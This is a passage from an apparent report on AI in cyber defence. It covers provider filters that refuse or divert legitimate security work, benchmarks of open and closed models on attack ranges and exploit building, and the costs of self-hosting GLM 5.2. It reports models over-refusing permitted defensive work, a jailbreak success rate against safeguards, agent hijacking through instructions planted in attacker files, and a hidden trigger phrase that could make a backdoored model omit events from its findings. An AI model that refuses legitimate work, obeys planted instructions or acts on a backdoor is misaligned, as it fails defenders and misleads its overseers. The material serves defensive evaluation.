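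When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that fewer than 5% of all sessions fell back to a weaker model, according to The Hacker News (2026). This is not the filters' false-positive rate, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to block and covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. If 4% of sessions concerned security, a filter could divert every one of them and still stay under 5%. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took the figure for a false-positive rate and reported seeing far more mistakes than that on legitimate security work.

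Security workers' first impressions suggest that the rate for their work was much higher. The same practitioner said that mentions of CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws, often triggered the fallback. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the service also diverted his routine incident-response and forensic tasks. Neither said how many requests were diverted. Opus 4.8 still answers diverted requests unless it refuses them too.

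The independent tests with numbers mostly concern offensive work:

- raesene, in *Pentest Tests*, tried six penetration-testing scenarios. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on all six, and Fable 5 also refused all six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code did attempt the work, but it ran out of time in at least two scenarios.
- In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security operations in two or three runs out of five.
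- Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models harmless test servers with realistic web addresses. Refusal rates ranged from 3% for NVIDIA's open Nemotron Super to 100% for three closed models.

Anthropic blocks penetration testing in Fable 5 on purpose, so by its standard those refusals were not mistakes. They are still an obstacle for a team that wants to test its own defences. Nemotron had a low refusal rate, but it scored only 2% on a measure that combined willingness with skill. A team choosing on refusal rate alone would have passed over Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model that refused 13% of the time but scored 74% on the same measure.

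A single test can also mislead because refusals vary from day to day. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report from July, security professionals complained that on different days the same request could get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal, even after the provider had verified them.

Developers have generally tightened their safeguards as their models have become better at hacking. OpenAI said that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledged that this can inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic has since relaxed its filters a little. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports that the new model's filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger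 more often than the filters on Opus 5, which scored lower on most of Anthropic's hacking tests. A defender who wants the strongest publicly available Claude model therefore has to accept more refusals.

The strict filters do seem to hinder attackers. SC Media reported that Anthropic's automated attacks got past Fable 5's safeguards 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks. But a provider that loosened its filters to help defenders would probably lose some of this protection.

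None of these tests repeats the Scale AI study on current models, so they don't show how often a typical responder is now refused. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure their own rate. A team could take requests from past incidents, remove sensitive data, send each request to several models more than once, and record the refusals by task. The results would be more useful for choosing a fallback model than any published average.

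### Why the text is not enough

Jones and colleagues concluded that agents cannot reliably verify a user's authorisation. Refusing all work on live systems would make agents useless to many professionals, while accepting every claim of permission would let attackers get help by lying.

Models have both wrongly doubted claims of authorisation and accepted them too easily. The ones in the Scale AI study apparently distrusted people who said they had permission. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs that were described to four models as authorised penetration tests. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and tasks. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it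 cannot verify.

Refusing when in doubt is not always safe. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) warns that an AI tool can help the attacker by refusing to analyse malicious code.

Unless a provider has already checked who the user is, it still has to decide from the request.

### Judging a request by its technical content

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company Irregular, proposes a more consistent way to decide which requests a model should refuse. The researchers asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy those files elsewhere and delete the activity logs. All three models refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical.

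Their framework rates what the model would do, regardless of what users say about their purpose. Experts developed its five dimensions by looking for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, then adding or redefining dimensions to distinguish them.

One example is a request to review a company's DNS configuration file. DNS is the system that directs internet users to the right server for a web address. The user asks the model to propose settings that protect against forged addresses and emails, or to report on the trade-offs if the changes might slow the system down.

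| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were an attacker | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the model's answer would show | Practitioner, with about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
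| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Quite uncommon |

Whether the request is allowed depends on the provider's policy as well as the ratings. The strictest of the three sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it would refuse this one, which has medium risk. The other two policies use all five dimensions, and both would allow it. Linder and colleagues do not recommend any of the three, but say that the strictest would certainly block many useful defensive requests.

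They do not explain the medium rating. The reason may be that a bad DNS change can cut off a company's website and email, but another expert could reasonably rate the risk low. Under the strictest policy, a low rating would reverse the decision.

If a provider could apply the framework reliably, claims of permission would make no difference, which would remove the effect that Campbell and colleagues found. Linder and colleagues rate a request to search a network log for signs of intrusion as having significant defensive benefit, so a filter that applied the framework to the task, and not to the attack code in the attached logs, would probably have let more of Hugging Face's analysis through.

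This would be difficult to put into practice. The experts rated their examples by hand, and a provider would need software to do the same for a huge number of requests. Even the experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. They found the frequency of legitimate use especially subjective, and suggest that providers estimate it from real data. The paper contains no test of how many mistaken refusals the framework would prevent.

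An attacker could also split an operation into small requests that each look harmless. Rating each request separately would miss this, so providers would still have to monitor whole conversations and accounts.

The framework also cannot distinguish between people who make the same request for different reasons. A penetration tester and an intruder who ask for the same exploit would get the same ratings, so a policy based only on the ratings would have to help both or neither. Linder and colleagues therefore suggest that providers could combine the ratings with identity checks and apply a more permissive policy to verified users.

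## What open models can do in attack and defence

A model that never refuses helps defenders only if it can do the work. The most detailed public comparisons of open-weight and closed models on security tasks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its published comparisons cover attack skills, so they only partly show how useful a model would be to defenders.

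### AISI's tests in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models of various ages on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

Each of the 70 short tasks tests a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or taking a compiled program apart to see how it works. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need:

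- 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst.
- 25 suit an apprentice with about one to three years' experience.
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

A model gets five attempts at each task. In each attempt it can use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include results from older models.

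The simulated attacks take place on cyber ranges, practice networks with flaws built in. On a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI measured the capability lag by finding the closed model with the most similar results to the open model's and counting the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM 5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

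The open models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM 5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even at release.

AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treated the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Failing to sustain a plan would also matter to defenders, since reconstructing an intrusion is a long task.

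The open models were cheaper. At their developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM 5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both solved every time. These prices are for hosted services, so a team that runs a model on its own hardware will have different costs.

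### Turning known flaws into attacks

A flaw that crashes a program does not necessarily let an attacker break in. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn such flaws into working attacks. It uses 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored the paper.

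For each flaw, the agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to build an attack that ran its own code on the target. To prove success, it had to retrieve a secret string that it could not otherwise reach. Another AI agent then checked that the attack had used the intended flaw.

The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program sits in memory so that an attacker cannot predict addresses. They then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

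| Model | Flaws exploited with defences off | Still exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM 5.2, was the only open-weight model in the test, and it exploited less than 0.5% of the flaws. Its attempts lasted 118 minutes on average, so it nearly always ran out of time. More time might have helped, but Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, even with six hours. GLM 5.1 also refused 23 of the tasks.

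GLM 5.1 would have given an attacker little help on these tasks, especially against a system with its normal defences on. Defenders also write exploits, and the model would have helped them just as little with that work.

The closed models were tested with access that most people do not have. Wang and colleagues ran the main tests through OpenAI's and Anthropic's verified-access schemes, which removed the filters. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts, most of them before the agent took any action. A security team without verified access would have got more working exploits from GLM 5.1, which produced four, than from GPT-5.5.

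### Kimi K3

The open-weight model Kimi K3 seemed nearly as good as the best closed models when it was released in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM 5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

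The two institutes also tested models on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM 5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. An attacker may need only one success. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the 10% figure is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with true rates from less than 1% to more than 40%. On a real network, the failed attempts might also alert someone.

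Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion. The company found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM 5.2 at carrying out long attacks. On FrontierCyber, its test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, Kimi K3 made progress but solved none of the tasks.

### The frontier in December 2026

Closed models have improved considerably since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended network with a route built in for the attacker, Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate way in.

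AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulated company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. The models began on a machine with network access but no account. Their goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password.

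GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

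Other tests show the same jump. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on FrontierCyber, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest category, "elite". On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos Preview scored about 17% in May, with 157 flaws, although the two tests may have used different time limits and tools.

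Open-weight models have improved too. On 8 December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI had described Zero Energy as its hardest.

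Mythos 5 is the restricted model that went offline after the US government's order in June. About five months later, anyone could download a model that did as well on these ranges. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and the downloadable model is still far behind the newest closed ones, but AISI had never seen an open-weight model at this level.

### What a lag in months means

Researchers outside AISI have arrived at similar figures. Barry's undated analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines several security benchmarks. On that index, GLM 5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarises research on the length of hacking tasks that models can complete,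 puts GLM 5 at 5.7 months behind.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM 5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM 5.2 | Almost 7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM 5 | 5.7 |
| Barry, combined index | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |
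| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, from the release of Mythos 5 to that of the open weights |

Epoch AI's measurements from January 2026 put open-weight models an average of four months behind in general AI ability, so they may be slightly further behind in security. AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The long narrowing from 2025 seems to have slowed or stopped, though the tests have changed so much that a difference of a month or two means little.

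The gap in ability that a lag represents depends on how fast models improve. Research on time horizons measures ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For models since 2024, this time horizon has doubled about every 5.7 months. If it doubles every D months, a model that trails by L months can handle tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the leader can. At the recent rate, that is 0.61 times as long for a four-month lag and 0.43 times as long for a seven-month lag. When the best closed models could do tasks of about three hours, an open model with a lag in this range would have managed tasks of roughly 80 to 115 minutes.

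This calculation assumes steady progress, but progress in 2026 was uneven. GLM 5.2 was at most seven months behind by AISI's count, yet it reached step 11 on The Last Ones when the leading American models were averaging 28.5. AISI counts back to the last closed model that the open one could match, which in this case came before the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring. In July, AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so, at least on the ranges.

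A larger token budget can also raise a model's score. When researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. With open models, a user can buy far more tokens for the same money, which might close some of their gap with closed models. But when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per short task, the open models still matched the same closed ones as before, presumably because every model benefited.

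### Tests of defensive work

None of the tests above involves protecting a system. Some of the skills they test are also useful for defence, since analysts take programs apart to study malware. But sorting alerts and reconstructing events from logs require different skills, and there is much less evidence comparing open and closed models on those tasks than on attack.

Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM 5.2 on investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. It reports that the model did well compared with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at half the cost, but gives no scores. Those two models are newer and stronger than the ones GLM 5.2 matched in AISI's tests, so open models may lag closed ones by less in defensive work. Alternatively, the tests may have been too easy to separate the models. CrowdStrike gives a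 figure for its result on log queries, but it covers only that task.

Patching is easier to test because researchers can ask a model to fix a known flaw, then check that the original input no longer triggers it and that the rest of the program still works. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier security benchmarks, seven of which involve no exploitation. These seven cover writing patches, writing secure code and reproducing known flaws, and range from 105 to 1,658 tasks. The best models already score highly on many existing benchmarks, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

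Log analysis and triage are probably harder to benchmark. A good test needs records of real intrusions, which victims have good reason to keep private, and a reliable account of what happened. The Hugging Face investigation supplied both, for one company and one model. If Hugging Face could share a cleaned version of those logs, researchers could give it to several models and compare the models' timelines.

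Attackers can also tolerate less reliable tools than defenders can. An intruder can use a tool that works one time in ten, but an analyst who has to check every answer from an unreliable triage model might be quicker without it. In tests of hacking ability, a model often gets several attempts, and a secret string proves that it succeeded. Average scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a defender could trust the model with alerts.

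Attackers' files may also contain instructions meant to take over an AI agent that reads them, a technique known as agent hijacking. CAISI found GLM 5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. That result may matter more to an incident response team than the model's score on a cyber range.

Trials inside an organisation should be more informative than any benchmark. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* covers the UK government's tests of frontier models in its own cyber defence.

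### Who benefits from a short lag

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, the same head start that Anthropic meant to give defenders by restricting Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's users had about five months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, minus the weeks when the government's order kept Mythos 5 offline. Many organisations need longer than that to install a patch, as Sundaram pointed out in April.

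A longer lag would give those organisations more time, but it would leave defenders who rely on open models further behind. Suppose only the best closed models of December 2026 can find a certain flaw in a hospital's software. If the lag is five months and the hospital uses only open models, it could not find the flaw with its own tools until about May 2027.

Whether this endangers the hospital depends on which models its attackers can use. If safeguards keep them from using the best closed models, they have the same open models as the hospital and will not find the flaw any sooner. If they can get around the safeguards, they have five months to exploit the flaw. A shorter lag would reduce that risk, but attackers who had been relying on open models would get the better model on the same day as the hospital.

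Open models' lag behind the frontier hardly matters for some work, such as the log analysis at Hugging Face. It matters more in searching for unknown flaws, because the side that finds a flaw first has the advantage, and finding it first depends on how its tools compare with the other side's. New open frontier models would therefore help defenders and attackers most with the same tasks.

### Why scores do not measure protection

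Finding a flaw makes people safer only once someone fixes it, and fixing was the slow part in Project Glasswing. Models that score better at finding flaws could make systems less secure for a while if attackers exploit new findings faster than maintainers fix them.

Ranges also leave out much of what protects a real network. On The Last Ones, nobody is watching, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. Zorz lists further limits that AISI acknowledged:

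- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

A median attack time of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to intervene. Many organisations have no such team on duty, though, and even at Hugging Face nobody stopped the intruder until after the weekend.

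In other respects the tests may understate the danger. AISI noted that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Scores on older tests also become less informative as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32% in July. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. The newer flaws may be harder, or discussions of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Defenders have to deal with new flaws, so the lower score is probably the better guide.

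Researchers could measure protection directly by having a model defend a cyber range and counting how often the same attack still succeeds. Repeating the test with an open model, a closed model and no model would show how much each model adds to ordinary security tools.

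## What it takes to run an open model for defence

GLM 5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but few organisations that might want the same fallback have Hugging Face's hardware and staff. The model is free to download, and the cloud company Lambda lists it under the permissive MIT licence, but users still have to pay for hardware, staff and checking.

### Hardware

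GLM 5.2 has about 743 billion parameters, most of them in separate blocks called experts. For each token, it uses only about 39 billion parameters, including 8 of its 256 experts. This makes it fast for its size. But the next token may need different experts, so the graphics processors (GPUs) have to hold all 256 in memory.

How much memory that takes depends on how precisely the file stores each number. A user's post on Hugging Face gives these sizes and set-ups:

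| Version | Storage per parameter | File size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 bytes | About 1,790 GB | Several servers |
| FP8 | 1 byte | About 893 GB | One server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs |
| NVFP4 | Half a byte for most | About 465 GB | One server with newer NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs |
| MXFP4 | Half a byte for most | About 446 GB | One server with eight AMD MI355X GPUs |

vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its guide *GLM-5.2* describes FP8 as the practical default. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory in total, which leaves about 235 GB for the text the model is working on once the FP8 model file is loaded.

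The model can in principle take in a million tokens at once, but vLLM recommends eight B200 GPUs for that, and one of its sample configurations limits the input to about 131,000 tokens. The lower limit may not matter much to an investigator. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face log took 200 tokens, the log would run to about 3.5 million tokens, and the harness would have to give it to the model in pieces under either limit.

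Hugging Face also relied on compression, which can make a model less accurate. A team should therefore test the version it will run rather than rely on scores for a less compressed one.

### Software and staff

Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, can load the weights, share the GPUs among several requests and accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a team can often move a harness from a closed model to GLM 5.2 by changing an address and a few settings.

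The server's settings need care, because problems with them are easy to fix ahead of time but much harder to fix during an intrusion. When GLM 5.2 requests a log search, it writes the request in its own format, and the server needs the right parser to turn that into an instruction the harness can carry out. With the wrong parser, the harness may receive the request as ordinary text and do nothing. vLLM also advises teams to use the latest development version of its software if they want to combine tools with the model's fastest way of generating text.

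In one of vLLM's configurations, the model generates about 70 tokens a second for a single user, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 14 seconds. By default, the model also reasons at length before answering, which adds to that time. This speed is enough for reading logs.

Someone also has to patch the server, control access to it, and test each new model. theCUBE Research warns that self-hosting moves risk to the defender instead of removing it, and that almost no enterprise has the staff to set up such a system well. A hospital with a handful of IT workers is unlikely to employ anyone who has run an eight-GPU server.

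### Two costed examples

A large bank that wants GLM 5.2 available at all times could rent a server with eight H200s. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price in November 2026 at $4.61 per GPU per hour, which is $36.88 an hour for the server, or about $323,000 a year. A comparable server from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an on-demand price of $63.30 an hour, or about $554,000 a year, according to Vantage's *p5en.48xlarge*. If the bank also needs one full-time engineer at $200,000 a year, the total is about $520,000 to $750,000. A large bank could afford that, especially if the server also sorted alerts and checked code between incidents.

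A regional hospital might rent the same server only when it needs it. If it runs four one-day drills a year and has one five-day incident, the server would cost about $12,000 a year. This assumes the hospital books server time for the drills in advance, at the $47.76 an hour listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, and pays the on-demand price during the incident. Ten hours of an engineer's time each month, at $100 an hour, would add another $12,000.

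But the hospital can't predict when an incident will happen, and it might not find a server when it needs one. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of listings for the H100, the H200's predecessor, and 15% for the B200. Many of the other listings did not show stock, so true availability was probably higher. The FP8 version also takes about 20 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, so the hospital would need a copy already stored with the cloud provider.

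Prices are also hard to predict, so a budget based on one month's price could be badly wrong by the next. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that AWS raised the advance-booking price for a server with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions in January. By August it was $47.76, 38% more than at the start of the year. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H200 at $6.88 per GPU per hour, up 14.7% in a week, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of NVIDIA's advanced chips.

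Both examples use rented machines, so the data still sits in another company's building. An organisation that cannot accept this has to buy the server and provide the power and cooling itself.

### Renting the model from a cloud host

Paying a cloud company per token to run GLM 5.2 is far cheaper. CloudPrice lists the model at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written on Baseten, and about 10% more on Microsoft's Azure. An investigation that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $162 on Baseten, or less with the discount for text the model has already processed. The bank would have to run nearly 2,000 such investigations a year for its dedicated server to be cheaper, even at the median rent and without counting the engineer.

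For most organisations, then, the reason to run a large model themselves is control. Using a cloud host brings back a third party that receives the logs, can add filters and can close the account. The host would also have to obey any US limits on Chinese models.

The team could remove passwords and keys before sending the logs, but a simple search would probably miss many, as it did at Hugging Face.

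Renting an open model still has one advantage over renting a closed one. Several companies host the same weights, so a team can keep accounts with two of them and switch if one refuses or fails. The model's own behaviour should stay much the same if both hosts run the same version. With a closed model, switching provider often means switching to a different model.

A small organisation can also keep an incident response firm on contract and ask whether that firm has a tested local model. The firm can spread the cost of hardware and staff over many clients, but the organisation would again be trusting an outsider with its data.

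### Smaller models

A small model needs much less hardware. A 14-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take up 14 GB and fit on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. At Sarı's median price of $0.48 an hour, renting that card all year costs about $4,200. An L40S, a 48 GB card for servers, costs about $14,000. It could hold a compressed model the size of the 49-billion-parameter one CrowdStrike trained to write log queries.

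The small models that alliance members have promoted do narrow jobs, such as sorting alerts, writing queries or locating known flaws. A model trained to rank one company's alerts may be little use for explaining an unfamiliar script, and small models are generally worse at long investigations. Specialising a model also requires suitable training data. CrowdStrike has a great deal of it, but a town council does not and would probably have to use a model that someone else had specialised.

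A team can combine the two kinds by having a small model read everything and pass the suspicious parts to a larger one. This saves money, but anything suspicious that the small model misses won't reach the larger model or the analyst. The team should therefore check a random sample of the material the small model didn't pass on.

Spheron, which sells GPU hosting, describes a model in between, GLM-5.3-Flash, which was released on 26 August and has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active at a time. Four H200s could hold it at one byte per parameter, which would halve the bank's rent. It has the MIT licence, but Z.ai changed the licence for the full-size GLM 5.3, so a team that plans to upgrade should read the new terms first.

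### When a cheaper model costs more

The price of running a model is only part of the cost of using it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, make this argument about the search for software flaws. They use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving, prioritising and fixing security bugs, and they divide the cost of a search into five parts:

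C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating possible findings, including the model and its tools. C_V is the cost of validating them by reproducing each one and removing duplicates. C_I is the cost of working out how much harm a flaw could do, C_R is the cost of preparing a fix with tests, and C_T is the cost of reviewing and releasing that fix.

If the model produces N reports, and a fraction p of them are real security flaws, the cost of each confirmed flaw is:

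(C_G + C_V) / (N × p)

Validating N reports costs N × h × w, where h is the hours needed to check one report and w is the checker's hourly cost. False reports therefore increase the cost without increasing the number of confirmed flaws.

Take two invented models that search the same code and find the same 50 flaws. Each report takes an hour to check, at $150.

| | More expensive model | Cheaper model |
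|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the search | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 400 |
| Real flaws | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of checking | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | $500 | $1,240 |

The cheaper model saves $8,000 on the search but adds $45,000 in checking costs. It would save money overall only if it produced at most 53 extra false reports.

The best real figures in Pesoli and colleagues' paper come from a search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 described security vulnerabilities, so Firefox's developers received about five reports for each vulnerability. Some of the other 90 may have been ordinary bugs worth fixing. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour. They do not know how long the checks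 took.

The paper shows what a team has to measure before calling an open-weight model cheaper, but it has no comparable figures for one, so it does not show that open models cost more overall. Pesoli and colleagues favour using open models for parts of the work, such as first-pass filtering, drafting patches and analysing private code, because defenders "cannot safely depend on a small number of frontier providers".

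The software around the model, called a harness, can also change the result. At the false-alarm rates CrowdStrike reported, its own harness left about 1.25 reports to check for each real flaw, compared with nearly five for a generic one. A harness can make each check faster by supplying an input that crashes the program, since a reviewer can run that input in minutes. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Bynario, which the paper cites as an early example of this kind of system, so they may have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

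If a hospital's engineers can install only 20 patches a month, 200 correct reports will mostly lengthen their queue. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, guidance published in April by the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and others, warned security teams to expect more flaws, more exploits and more pressure to patch. Pesoli and colleagues agree. They would judge a search of open source software by how many accepted fixes it yields per hour of the maintainers' time, and they want companies that run such searches to check the findings and draft fixes before sending them to volunteer maintainers.

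The same reasoning applies to log analysis, though the paper does not cover it. An analyst who has to follow up many false leads may lose the time the model saved.

### Risks the defender takes on

#### Hidden behaviour

The developer of a model, or someone who altered it later, could have trained it to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. An intruder who knew the phrase could plant it in a log so that the model left certain events out of its timeline. Testing will probably miss this unless the tests include the phrase. Cutting the model off from the internet would stop it from sending data out, but not from giving a misleading answer. The best protection is to check important conclusions against the original logs, or with a model from another developer.

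#### Origin

GLM 5.2 comes from a Chinese company, which worries some governments and customers. Running the model on an isolated server sends no data to the developer, unlike using a service in China. But theCUBE Research points out that a company that switches from a closed American model to an open Chinese one replaces one opaque dependency with another. The company also has to wait for the Chinese developer's next version. EconoTimes reported in November that GLM 5.5, expected that month, might not appear until 2027.

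#### Altered copies

Anyone can upload a modified model to a public hub under a familiar name. Hugging Face hosts at least one copy of GLM 5.2 under an unrelated account, and a user has reported it as spam. This is not evidence that the copy is harmful, but a hurried responder could easily download it by mistake.

Even careful teams usually have to trust several publishers. The files in vLLM's guide come from Z.ai, NVIDIA, AMD and Red Hat, because other companies made the compressed versions and some of the add-ons. The Safetensors format stops a weights file from running hidden code, but the guide's command for AMD's version uses the option "trust-remote-code", which lets the server run code supplied with a model. A team should download from the publisher's official account, read any such code, record the file's checksum (a fingerprint that changes if the file does) and keep its own copy.

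#### Too much authority

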